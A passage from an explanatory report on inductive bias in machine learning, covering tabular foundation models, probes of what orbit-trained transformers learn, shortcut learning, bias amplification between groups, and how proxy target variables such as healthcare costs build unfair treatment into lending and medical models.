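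Most generators start with a random diagram of causes and effects, in which each variable is a noisy function of the variables that influence it. They take the columns and the label from these variables. TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2, includes functions built from trees, so its network also learns to favour patterns with sharp steps parallel to the axes. *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI, 2026) describes a generator that discards every table whose label can't be predicted from its columns, which excludes the random labels on which the no-free-lunch theorem depends.

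In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) argue that standard generators produce tables that are too tidy, with smooth distributions, no missing values and no misleading correlations. Their own generator adds such defects, and can include a column that predicts the label well in the labelled rows but weakly or in the wrong direction in the rows to predict. They changed only the artificial tables, keeping the network, training method and computing budget the same, and accuracy on real tables improved, mostly where the data were irregular. This is good evidence that the generator itself matters. Their criticism about missing values no longer applies to every developer, since Neuralk-AI removes cells from half of its training tables.

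A lender needs to know whether the artificial tables resemble loan data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) concludes that no single generator is likely to cover the variety of real tables. Some developers therefore add real tables to the training data, but far fewer real tables are available, and developers must keep them separate from the tables used for testing.

Newer designs also address the weaknesses found in 2022. *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) describes a model that multiplies each value by a set of learned frequencies and takes sines and cosines of the results. Suppose two applicants have rescaled incomes of 0.50 and 0.51. The cosine of 100π times the income is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. These nearly identical inputs are now far apart, so the weight updates from their errors no longer cancel, and the network can quickly learn a sharp difference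 between them. Treating each column separately also preserves the original columns, which simple networks tended to mix together.

### Where tabular foundation models still fall behind

Most benchmarks test a model on rows drawn at random from the same table as its training rows. In practice, a hospital may want predictions for a clinic that contributed no data, or a bank may want them for next year's applicants. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 models on a collection of 142 datasets that includes such cases. Tabular foundation models were clearly best on half of the datasets and matched the best conventional method on another fifth. Conventional methods were clearly better on the remaining 42.

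The foundation models appeared to be weak on data that change over time, very wide tables, and columns with many categories, but much of this was an effect of dataset size. For example, 57% of the datasets with a time split had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. Once Purucker and colleagues allowed for this, worse results were predicted only by having more than 100,000 rows and by having to predict for groups absent from the training data. Several of the researchers had helped to build the foundation models they tested, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate these weaknesses.

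Prior Labs then adjusted its generator to produce more tables with many columns, many categories, and test rows from unfamiliar groups. In September 2026 it reported ranking first overall on the same benchmark, although carefully tuned conventional networks still led on grouped, time-ordered and large data. Prior Labs reports that its models match the best conventional methods on grouped and time-ordered tables of up to 100,000 rows. The comparison is not quite equal, because on some datasets the company gave its models a column identifying the group, which the benchmark's usual procedure removes. On TabArena, a leaderboard based mainly on random splits, foundation models ranked ahead of tuned tree ensembles in November 2026.

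Some simple rules are still hard for models to learn. One is parity, a longer version of the fruit growers' rule, in which the outcome depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is even. With eight random yes-or-no columns, knowing any seven gives no clue to the outcome. In Neuralk-AI's own tests, only three models solved this problem, and two of them were Neuralk-AI's.

### Did a model trained on orbits learn mechanics?

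A developer can read the assumptions in a table generator, but it is harder to know what a network favours after training on real or realistic sequences. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called an inductive bias probe. The probe examines how a model extrapolates from a few examples. This should reveal what the model favours, because the data alone never determine how to extrapolate.

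Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for unfamiliar solar systems were almost perfect. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses, but Isaac Newton's laws explained them in terms of masses, positions and velocities, and also applied to other problems. The researchers wanted to know whether the network could only predict orbits, as Kepler did, or had learned something like Newton's laws.

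The probe starts with a small dataset whose outputs depend only on the true state of the system, here the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers train the network a little further on these examples, record its predictions for new inputs, and repeat this with 100 different datasets. The probe measures whether inputs with similar states keep getting similar predictions, and inputs with different states keep getting different ones. It doesn't measure accuracy, because there is no single correct extrapolation.

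The orbit network did poorly on this test. The researchers also trained it to predict the strength of gravity and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One depended on a single mass and did not include distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a simple method that had access to the true state, so the search did not cause the failure.

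Experiments with networks trained on the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead. The networks' top choice of move was legal more than 99% of the time. On new tasks, however, they tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. This preference is reasonable in networks trained only to predict the next move, but it works poorly when the task is to count the pieces.

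*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the orbit result to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

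In the network given 100 past positions, a weighted sum of the internal activity recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect). In the network given only two, a weighted sum recovered the force just as well (about 0.999). Two positions are enough in Newton's theory because they give the planet's location and velocity. The Keplerian network, which had 100 positions, predicted future positions more accurately, so anyone choosing on accuracy alone would have picked it.

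This shows that a small change in design can determine which regularity a network learns, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Every sun in the new simulations had the same mass, which makes the force easier to work out. Liu and colleagues looked for the force inside the network but did not test whether the network would use it on a new task. They also knew to try two positions because they already knew the law.

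### Language models

Language models learn to predict the next piece of text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued that this training should make them more accurate when the task is familiar or the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even where likelihood has nothing to do with correctness. Decoding a simple cipher tests this well because the same mechanical steps work for any message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

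OpenAI's o1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, reduced this problem without removing it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) found large improvements on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. The model still did better, and needed less reasoning, when the task or answer was common. Much stronger models have since replaced both systems, so these figures are a poor guide to accuracy today, but it is still worth testing whether newer models do better on common tasks and answers.

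Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of their orbit test on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the strength of the force given for ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training text. The instructions did not state that the numbers were forces, so the models may have learned the law but not recognised that it applied. Their performance would then have depended on how the task was presented.

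A model's predictions can change with the format of the data even when the content stays the same. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan, Chen and Cho in which language models made inconsistent predictions about a molecule depending on how its structure was written. Column order raises a similar problem, because a language model receives a table row as a sequence even though the order doesn't change the row's meaning. Order can also affect tabular foundation models, so TabPFN-3.5 by default averages eight predictions, each from a differently shuffled version of the table.

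A bank that uses a language model can easily check for this by submitting the same application several times, with the lines in a different order or income given per month instead of per year. If the decision changes, the model is responding to the form of the application. The bank can run this test without knowing whether the applicant would have repaid.

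## How does a preference for simple patterns lead to worse results for some groups?

A model's inductive bias becomes a social bias when the pattern it prefers works for most people but fails for a particular group. A model that responds to the layout of a form, by contrast, may treat everyone equally badly. Social bias can arise from a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Networks can also widen a gap between groups without a shortcut, even when every group supplies the same amount of data.

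### When a shortcut is cheaper than the real rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain shortcuts by treating learning as compression. Suppose a clerk wants to send the outcomes of N past loans to a colleague who already has the application forms. The clerk can send a rule that predicts the outcomes, followed by whatever the colleague needs to correct its mistakes. The total length is

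total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per outcome, given the rule

If a rule gives probability p to what happened, recording that outcome takes −log₂ p bits. A learner that minimises the total bits needed to describe the rule and record the outcomes accepts a more complicated rule only if it saves enough bits on the outcomes to offset its longer description.

Suppose 80% of a bank's applicants are salaried workers, who repay if their wages arrived every month last year and default otherwise. The other 20% are fruit growers, whose income arrives in autumn, and half of them repay. The shortcut "approve anyone with income every month" takes 20 bits to describe. It is right about every salaried worker and half of the growers, or 90% of applicants. A fuller rule that also considers harvests and savings takes 500 bits and is always right.

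If the shortcut gives each of its predictions a 90% probability, a correct one takes 0.152 bits and a wrong one takes 3.322 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per loan. The fuller rule requires no bits per loan once the clerk has described it.

| Past loans | Total cost of shortcut (bits) | Total cost of fuller rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 500 |
| 500 | 254 | 500 |
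| 1,000 | 489 | 500 |
| 1,024 | 500.3 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 2,365 | 500 |

The shortcut has the shorter total description until the bank has 1,024 past loans, which is the 480-bit difference in description length divided by 0.469 bits per loan. Until then, every mistake is the rejection of a grower who would have repaid. The false negative rate is 100% for growers and zero for salaried workers, although the model is 90% accurate overall. The shortcut persists for longer when the group is smaller. If growers were 2% of applicants, it would be right 99% of the time and would have the shorter total description until the bank had about 5,900 loans.

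The main objection to simplicity as a general principle was that a rule's length depends on the language used to express it. Marty and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a rule as simple if a particular network learns it quickly. To measure this, they train the network on data in which only one feature predicts the label, and add up the extra prediction error it makes before it has learned the rule.

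They tested the account on images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was low or high, and the digit's colour often indicated the answer. The theory predicted how many training images the network would need before it switched from relying on colour to relying on shape. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the real networks switched gradually, and the theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate feature. Real loan data contain many overlapping clues, so nobody could calculate the switching point of a bank's model this precisely.

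More data did not always make the networks more reliable. In another version of the experiment, each image carried one of many small watermarks, and each watermark was linked to the label only in images from particular sources. With a moderate amount of data the networks relied on shape, but with more data they memorised the watermarks because this improved their results in training. Similarly, if a bank collected more records from the same branches, its model might stop using a crude shortcut but then learn an elaborate one that fails at a new branch.

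A shortcut can also get ahead early in training because its signal is strong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this in a linear model with one real feature of strength β_c and one shortcut of strength β_s. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction α of the examples, it dominates when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

At 90% agreement, 2α − 1 is 0.8, so the shortcut's signal has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the real one. The 10% of people for whom the shortcut indicates the wrong answer get worse results.

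### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which shows up on an X-ray. A network that learns to spot drains will therefore recognise many patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) compared performance on images with and without drains using the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. An earlier study of a different collection of images found 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. In both studies, performance was worse for untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

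Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, connected this shortcut to a gap in accuracy between the sexes. Earlier studies had found that X-ray classifiers were more accurate for one sex than the other even after training on equal numbers of men and women, but nobody had explained why. Olesen and colleagues grouped images that the network represented in similar ways and compared the groups it classified best and worst, which led them to the drains. The network was more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

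In one of the researchers' two collections, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. Among patients with the condition, about 50% of each sex had one. A model that relies on drains should therefore raise more false alarms about men. The AUC differed significantly between the sexes on test images with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001), but not when the researchers made drains equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1).

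This is good evidence that drains caused much of the gap. However, a small difference may remain, and the best and worst groups of images also differed in the patients' other illnesses. The same method found a second cue, the wires of heart monitors, for atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung). Among sampled images of patients without atelectasis, 95% of those in the worst group showed wires, compared with 10% in the best group.

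The drain shortcut does not use the patient's sex, so hiding sex from the model would not have removed it. A real link between a group and a prediction can also be mistaken for a shortcut. For example, eye scans reveal a patient's age, which affects the risk of many diseases. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) points out that finding demographic information in a medical model does not show whether the model uses it to predict disease, or whether that use reflects real biology.

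### How a model can exaggerate a gap in its data

*Bias amplification* occurs when a model's predictions differ more between groups than the training data do, which is the definition in *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026). The excess comes from mistakes that favour one group over the other. Within any group,

share approved = share who repay + false positives − false negatives

where both kinds of mistake are shares of the whole group. Suppose 80% of the salaried workers repay. The gap between them and the growers in the records is 30 percentage points. The income shortcut approves 80% of the salaried workers and none of the growers, which makes a gap of 80 points. The extra 50 points are the growers who would have repaid. *BRIDGE the Gap* describes the same process in automated essay scoring, where amplification arises if English-language learners get more undeserved low scores and other pupils get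 more undeserved high ones.

A model can still be biased when its training data contain equal numbers from each group. In an experiment in *DPA* (2024), the training set had 288 photographs for each combination of man or woman and sink or no sink. The researchers then altered single pixels to create a hidden link between the person's sex and the sink. The more pixels they altered, the more biased the network's predictions became. Only one of the measures of bias amplification they compared registered the increase.

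### Unequal results without a shortcut or an imbalance

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, asked whether a network would still favour one group if both groups were the same size and nothing linked group to label. For groups α and β, they compared two gaps in test accuracy. The estimated disparity, d̃, comes from training a separate model on each group:

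d̃ = accuracy on α of a model trained on α − accuracy on β of a model trained on β

The observed disparity, d, comes from training one model on both groups:

d = accuracy on α of the joint model − accuracy on β of the joint model

The amplification factor, k = d/d̃, is the accuracy gap between two groups under one model trained on both (d), divided by the gap when each group has its own model (d̃). If separate models reached 95% and 85% accuracy and a joint model reached 94% and 82%, the gap would grow from 10 points to 12 and k would be 1.2. Bell and Sagun call a value above 1 *difficulty amplification*.

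Their controlled test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs sorted into 20 broad classes. A network called ResNet-18 could easily tell flowers from aquatic mammals but often confused medium-sized mammals with carnivores. The researchers merged these two problems into one, so that the network had to give one answer for flowers and carnivores and another for aquatic mammals and medium-sized mammals. The easy pair and the hard pair represented two social groups.

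The network learned the easy pair faster, but eventually classified every training image of both pairs correctly. On new images, it was still much less accurate on the hard pair, and the gap was larger than between models trained separately on each pair. The joint model had more training images than either separate model, so a shortage of data can't explain its larger gap. Joint training also widened the gap for images of clothing and handwritten letters, though only slightly for letters.

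Bell and Sagun then repeated the test on 30 sampled combinations of class pairs. ResNet-18 had a k of 1.19 ± 0.12, while LeNet, an older and simpler network, had 0.84 ± 0.04 and so narrowed the gap. ResNet-18's k is above 1 by only about one and a half times its margin of error, which is modest evidence of amplification, but the difference between the two networks is clearer. LeNet is still not a good choice, because the simpler models were inaccurate overall and may have had small gaps because they learned neither group well.

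Making ResNet-18 wider also brought k down almost to 1. During training, k rose to about 1.2 early on and then settled slightly above 1, so stopping early would have left a larger gap. Penalising large weights, a common technique, had almost no effect, which surprised the researchers. Penalising networks whose output changed too much or too little when the image changed slightly brought k below 1 at every setting they tried.

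An audit of the data alone would also have missed which pairs of classes the models would separate poorly. The distance between the average images of two classes explained almost none of the variation in how accurately the models separated them (R² = 0.058).

Two further experiments used pictures of people and their homes. FairFace is a collection of 97,698 photographs of faces, labelled with the race and age that annotators perceived. Bell and Sagun equalised the size and age distribution of its seven racial groups and trained ResNet-18 to sort the faces into nine age bands. The model was least accurate on faces labelled Black. The observed gap between this group and the others was larger than estimated in five of the six comparisons. The observed gap between faces labelled white and each other group was always smaller than estimated.

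Dollar Street contains 23,724 photographs of household objects and people around the world, in 138 classes and with each household's income. Bell and Sagun gave every income quarter the same number of images. The gap between the poorest quarter and each of the others was larger than when models were trained on each quarter separately, while the gaps between the richest quarter and the two middle ones were slightly smaller. This test is less controlled than the one on FairFace, because the quarters contained different mixtures of objects. The model also started from features learned on ImageNet, a collection that under-represents many parts of the world. That could explain why pictures from poor households were harder to classify, but Bell and Sagun argue that it can't explain the amplification.

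Bell and Sagun tried two remedies on FairFace. Giving the model about 1.6 times as many Black-labelled faces as faces from any other group substantially reduced the gaps with every other group. Keeping the data balanced but showing the model those faces twice as often also helped, though less. Equal numbers were the wrong target because the group with the worst results needed more data than the others. They present these only as possible remedies because they tested them on one group in one collection.

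### Why one model can serve two groups unequally

A straight line is enough to show how joint training can create a gap. Suppose the bank predicts how much an applicant can afford to repay each month. For every extra £100 of income, salaried workers can afford £10 more and growers £20 more. The bank has equal numbers of each, with the same average income and the same average repayment, but the variance of the salaried workers' incomes is four times as large. A separate line would fit each group perfectly. The best single line gives each group weight in proportion to its variance, so its slope is

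(4 × 10 + 1 × 20) ÷ 5 = 12

The shared slope is off by 2 for salaried workers and by 8 for growers. The average squared error is the variance times the square of the slope's error. In relative units, that is 4 × 2² = 16 for salaried workers and 1 × 8² = 64 for growers. The whole gap comes from using one slope for both groups.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) gives a general mathematical theory for linear models and a simplified kind of neural network. The theory closely matched simulations, and it reproduces amplification when the groups are equal and there is no shortcut. It also suggests that a network's preference for simple functions may not be the only cause of Bell and Sagun's result, since competition for shared weights can have a similar effect.

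Joint training can also narrow a gap between groups, so training a separate model for each group does not always fix it. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and gave wrong labels to 5% of the red ones and 25% of the green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour had very different error rates because the green labels were much noisier. A network trained on both colours did about equally well on each, because what it learned from the cleaner red data also applied to the green digits.

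The two studies differ on the effect of training time. In the theory, longer training increases amplification when a model has more parameters than training examples, and reduces it when the model has fewer. Bell and Sagun found the most amplification early in the training of a large network. The theory covers only simplified networks, so it doesn't refute their experiment. But developers have no general rule for when to stop training, so they have to measure the gap between groups as training proceeds.

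### Finding the cause of a gap

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to choose between remedies. They split each group's expected error into noise (N), a statistical bias term (B) and variance (V), so that

disparity = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available information. Each part calls for a different remedy.

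| Cause of the gap | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | The gap shrinks as the training set grows | Collect more examples, especially from the group with worse results |
| Statistical bias | The gap survives more data but changes with the kind of model | Use a model that can fit both groups |
| Noise | The gap survives both | Measure something new about the people concerned |

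The bank's single slope is a source of statistical bias, which more loan records would not fix. Noise would be the cause if the growers' repayments depended on the weather and the form had no question about crop insurance. Noise is hard to estimate, but with squared error it is the same for every model. Subtracting one model's gap from another's therefore cancels the noise and shows how much the choice of model contributes.

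Chen and colleagues used census records of 32,561 people and an ensemble of decision trees to predict who earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. They estimated from the trend that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. The false positive gap was already about 8 points, so more records of the same kind would hardly change it. One estimate put the noise at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women.

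They then looked for people about whom the model lacked information. Among managers and executives, it missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations the figures were 54% and 46%. A more detailed description of managerial jobs might therefore reduce this gap. In a second study, which predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. The model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who were only 3.4% of the sample, so a group's size did not reliably indicate how accurate the model was for that group.

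If one group's data is noisier than another's, no model can equalise their expected errors without new information or deliberate extra mistakes. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) quantifies this limit. If the best achievable error is 20% for growers and 5% for salaried workers, equal error rates mean an error of at least 20% for both groups. Unless the bank learned more about the growers, it could equalise the rates only by making more mistakes about salaried workers.

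Than also presents a theorem as proof that finite data cause disparities even when a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists. It shows that, for some source of data, the expected ratio of the groups' errors is at least one quarter. But equal errors give a ratio of one, which satisfies this bound, so the bound alone doesn't establish a disparity. Chen and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that small samples can produce one. But their method assumes the recorded outcome is correct, so it can't detect bias in a badly chosen target.

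### Can a different architecture reduce the gap?

If the kind of model contributes to a disparity, developers could look for one that contributes less. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, tested this on face identification, which means searching a gallery for the person shown in a given photograph. They trained 29 network designs in 355 runs on gender-balanced subsets of two face datasets, CelebA and VGGFace2. For each photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the network placed closer to it than a picture of the same person. The *rank disparity* is the difference between the average counts for men and women.

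Network designs differed widely in rank disparity, and accuracy predicted it poorly. Among reasonably accurate models, the correlation between error and disparity was 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. A developer who chose the most accurate network before checking for disparities could easily miss one that was nearly as accurate and had much less disparity.

The researchers then took the most promising design, a Dual Path Network, and defined 729 variants of its basic building block. To find networks with low error and low disparity, a search program trained some variants, used the results to choose others to try, and adjusted the training settings at the same time. On CelebA the resulting networks had errors of 3–4%. One standard network had a smaller disparity, but its error was 13%. The new networks also had smaller disparities on collections labelled by race and age, which the search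 had not used.

The improvement on VGGFace2 was much smaller. The new network had an error of 3.66% and a rank disparity of 0.23, compared with 3.56% and 0.27 for the standard Dual Path Network. Adding a conventional remedy, which deliberately mislabels some training images from the better-served group, had inconsistent effects on CelebA. It reduced one new network's disparity from 2.18 to 0.03 but raised its error from 3.25% to 5.20%. In the other two networks, it more than doubled the disparity and roughly tripled or quadrupled the error.

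Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are inherent in architectures. Their experiments show that architecture matters, but later work makes it hard to attribute a disparity to architecture alone. In *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025) tested ten models that predict gender from faces, using four training objectives and seven test collections in 266 combinations. Architecture, objective and data all affected the disparity between men and women. The same model could favour men on one gender-balanced collection of celebrity photographs and women on another.

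*Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) compares models that distinguish real faces from fakes such as printed photographs. It reports smaller demographic gaps for vision transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to one another, than for convolutional networks. On a demographic group absent from the training data, the best transformer wrongly rejected only 2.89% of real faces. But the transformers had also been trained beforehand on large image collections, so the smaller gaps could not be attributed to their design alone. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), a study of systems that recognise facial expressions, found that better architectures alone could not eliminate bias.

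A published ranking of architectures is therefore a poor basis for choosing a fair one. A developer would do better to train several architectures on the data for the intended use, test them on people like those the system will be used on, and compare the disparities between groups.

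## How does the choice of what to predict build bias into a model?

Comparing architectures shows which one predicts the recorded outcome most evenly across groups, but not whether that outcome was the right thing to predict. A bank wants creditworthy customers and a hospital wants to help its sickest patients, but no database has a column for creditworthiness or need, so someone has to choose an existing column as a substitute. A model can predict that substitute accurately for every group and still treat one group worse.

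### Turning an aim into a target variable

The target variable is the quantity that developers train a model to predict. When it is a proxy for something else, the model's miss has two parts:

aim − prediction = (aim − target) + (target − prediction)

Ordinary testing measures only the second part, because the test data contain the target but not the aim. More data and better models reduce only the second part. If the first part differs on average between two groups, even a model that predicts the target perfectly will reproduce that difference.

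Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examined eight systems that make important decisions about people. These are four of them.

| System | What the user wants to know | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether a child is being maltreated | Foster placement or several referrals within two years |
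| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs |

Each target can create a gap between groups. For example, if police watch one neighbourhood more closely than others, its residents are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct.

### The care-management algorithm

Researchers have studied the proxy in the last row most closely. Many US hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who needs them most. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores and inputs from one such software product, together with the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Outsiders rarely get this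 much access to a commercial system.

The program used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score was built to predict cost, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at the same score, so the gap probably wasn't only due to how doctors record diagnoses.

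The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Any model that predicts costs correctly reproduces this difference, so greater accuracy would not have helped.

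To see who had lost places, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A working model would probably shift fewer places, because it would have to predict illnesses that the researchers already knew about.

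The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Black share of top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
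| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors, who made the final decision for most patients, raised it much less. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

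The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

That was an experiment, and in 2019 the researchers only hoped that the company would build the change into later versions. In 2023, Wang and colleagues included the product, Optum's ImpactPro, in their case studies, which covered only systems still in use, and they gave its target as healthcare costs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* also describes such tools as often designed to predict spending. The change was easy to make and worked in testing, but it does not seem to have become standard.

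Checking for the problem has become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity can pick the least biased of several targets with data from only 1,024 patients, 3% of what was available.

### Labels from past decisions

Medical costs at least record something that happened to the patient, but other targets record only what an earlier decision-maker thought. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, notes that St George's Medical School used an admissions program that had learned, from the school's past decisions, to screen out women and racial minorities. Amazon's recruiting program penalised applicants from women's colleges.

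Testing such a model against more past decisions makes the problem worse. Suppose an admissions panel rejected 30% of well-qualified women and 10% of equally qualified men. A model that always agreed with the panel would be 100% accurate on this test, while one that corrected the prejudice would score lower.

A broad label can also include behaviour the model isn't meant to detect. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect fraud, which depends on intent, but its model predicted whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, so honest mistakes counted too. Investigators later found that the model's errors varied systematically with characteristics including age and disability.

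Coston proposes a test for models that may have learned the wrong thing. The evaluator names an outcome that the model must not be predicting, such as sex, and one or more acceptable stand-ins for the aim, such as grades or employment after graduation. After adjusting the score to each outcome separately, the evaluator compares the average losses. The model passes if there is strong evidence that

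loss on the forbidden outcome > loss on every acceptable outcome

A score with an average loss of 0.20 on grades and 0.16 on sex would predict an applicant's sex better than their grades. In Coston's admissions example, the model passed the test for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive, because the test is designed to avoid passing invalid models and may fail some valid ones.

Passing Coston's test doesn't prove that the target is right, either. Black and white patients had almost the same average care-management score (the 52nd and 50th percentiles), so the score was a very poor predictor of race. It was biased because it predicted cost, and Coston's test would allow that if the evaluator considered it acceptable.

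### Outcomes that nobody observes

Choosing a target also restricts the training data to people whose outcomes someone recorded. Suppose 1,000 fruit growers apply to a bank, which lends to the 200 who have a guarantor, and 180 of them repay. The repayment rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 18%, if the other 800 would all have defaulted, to 98%, if they would all have repaid. A model trained on some of the 200 loans will estimate the rate at about 90% and do well when tested on the rest, because the bank chose all 200 borrowers in the same way.

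Wang and colleagues found this gap in several systems. Upstart has data on defaults only for people who received loans, and HireVue, which scores job applicants, is trained on data about people employers have already hired. The Allegheny tool uses records of public services, so it has less information about families who can pay for private therapy. A group can also disappear from the records over time, for example if its members stop applying to employers whose software rates them poorly.

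Even a recorded outcome may reflect earlier treatment. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. This was true because hospitals often sent them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If a hospital gave these patients less care because the model rated them low risk, it could remove the treatment that had kept them safe.

The bank could fill the gap in its data by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. That costs money, and it may be years before the bank knows who repaid.

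### What the form can record

Before anyone trains a model, the questions on a form limit which differences between people the model can use. Suppose the bank's form has one box for average monthly income. A clerk who earns £2,000 every month and a grower who earns £24,000 each October both enter £2,000. If their other answers match, any model must give them the same prediction. The resulting error is noise in Chen and colleagues' sense, and only a new question on the form can reduce it.

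The Rockefeller Foundation's *Designing AI for the public good is in our hands* gives the examples of a gender field with only two options and a dispute over whether government contract forms should require a company registration number. A business can add a field to its own records fairly easily. Public bodies often combine data from many agencies, so they have to agree on a shared standard, and if that standard requires too much preparation, some groups may stop contributing data.

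The categories used in an audit also limit what it can examine. Obermeyer and colleagues put all patients who identified as Black in one group, including those who also gave another race. This gave them a clear comparison, but they could not study people with more than one racial or ethnic identity.

The decisions available to a system are also categories. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023), the UK's data protection regulator, warns that a system limited to approving or declining loans ignores the loans' terms. A lender could approve two groups equally often and still harm vulnerable borrowers with punitive terms.

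### Pooling groups in one model

A column can also mean different things for different people. Suppose the bank has records of 900 settled workers and 100 travelling ones. Settled workers who moved house last year had often lost a job, while travelling workers who moved had usually found one.

| | Moved last year | Did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Settled workers | 100 of 300 repaid | 500 of 600 repaid |
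| Travelling workers | 50 of 60 repaid | 10 of 40 repaid |
| Both groups together | 150 of 360 repaid (42%) | 510 of 640 repaid (80%) |

A model that knows only whether people moved, and approves anyone with at least an even chance of repaying, will accept those who stayed and refuse those who moved. It judges 700 of the 900 settled workers correctly (78%) but only 20 of the 100 travelling workers. Its overall accuracy of 72% would not alarm anyone who saw only that figure. The opposite rule, used only for the travelling workers, would judge 80 of them correctly.

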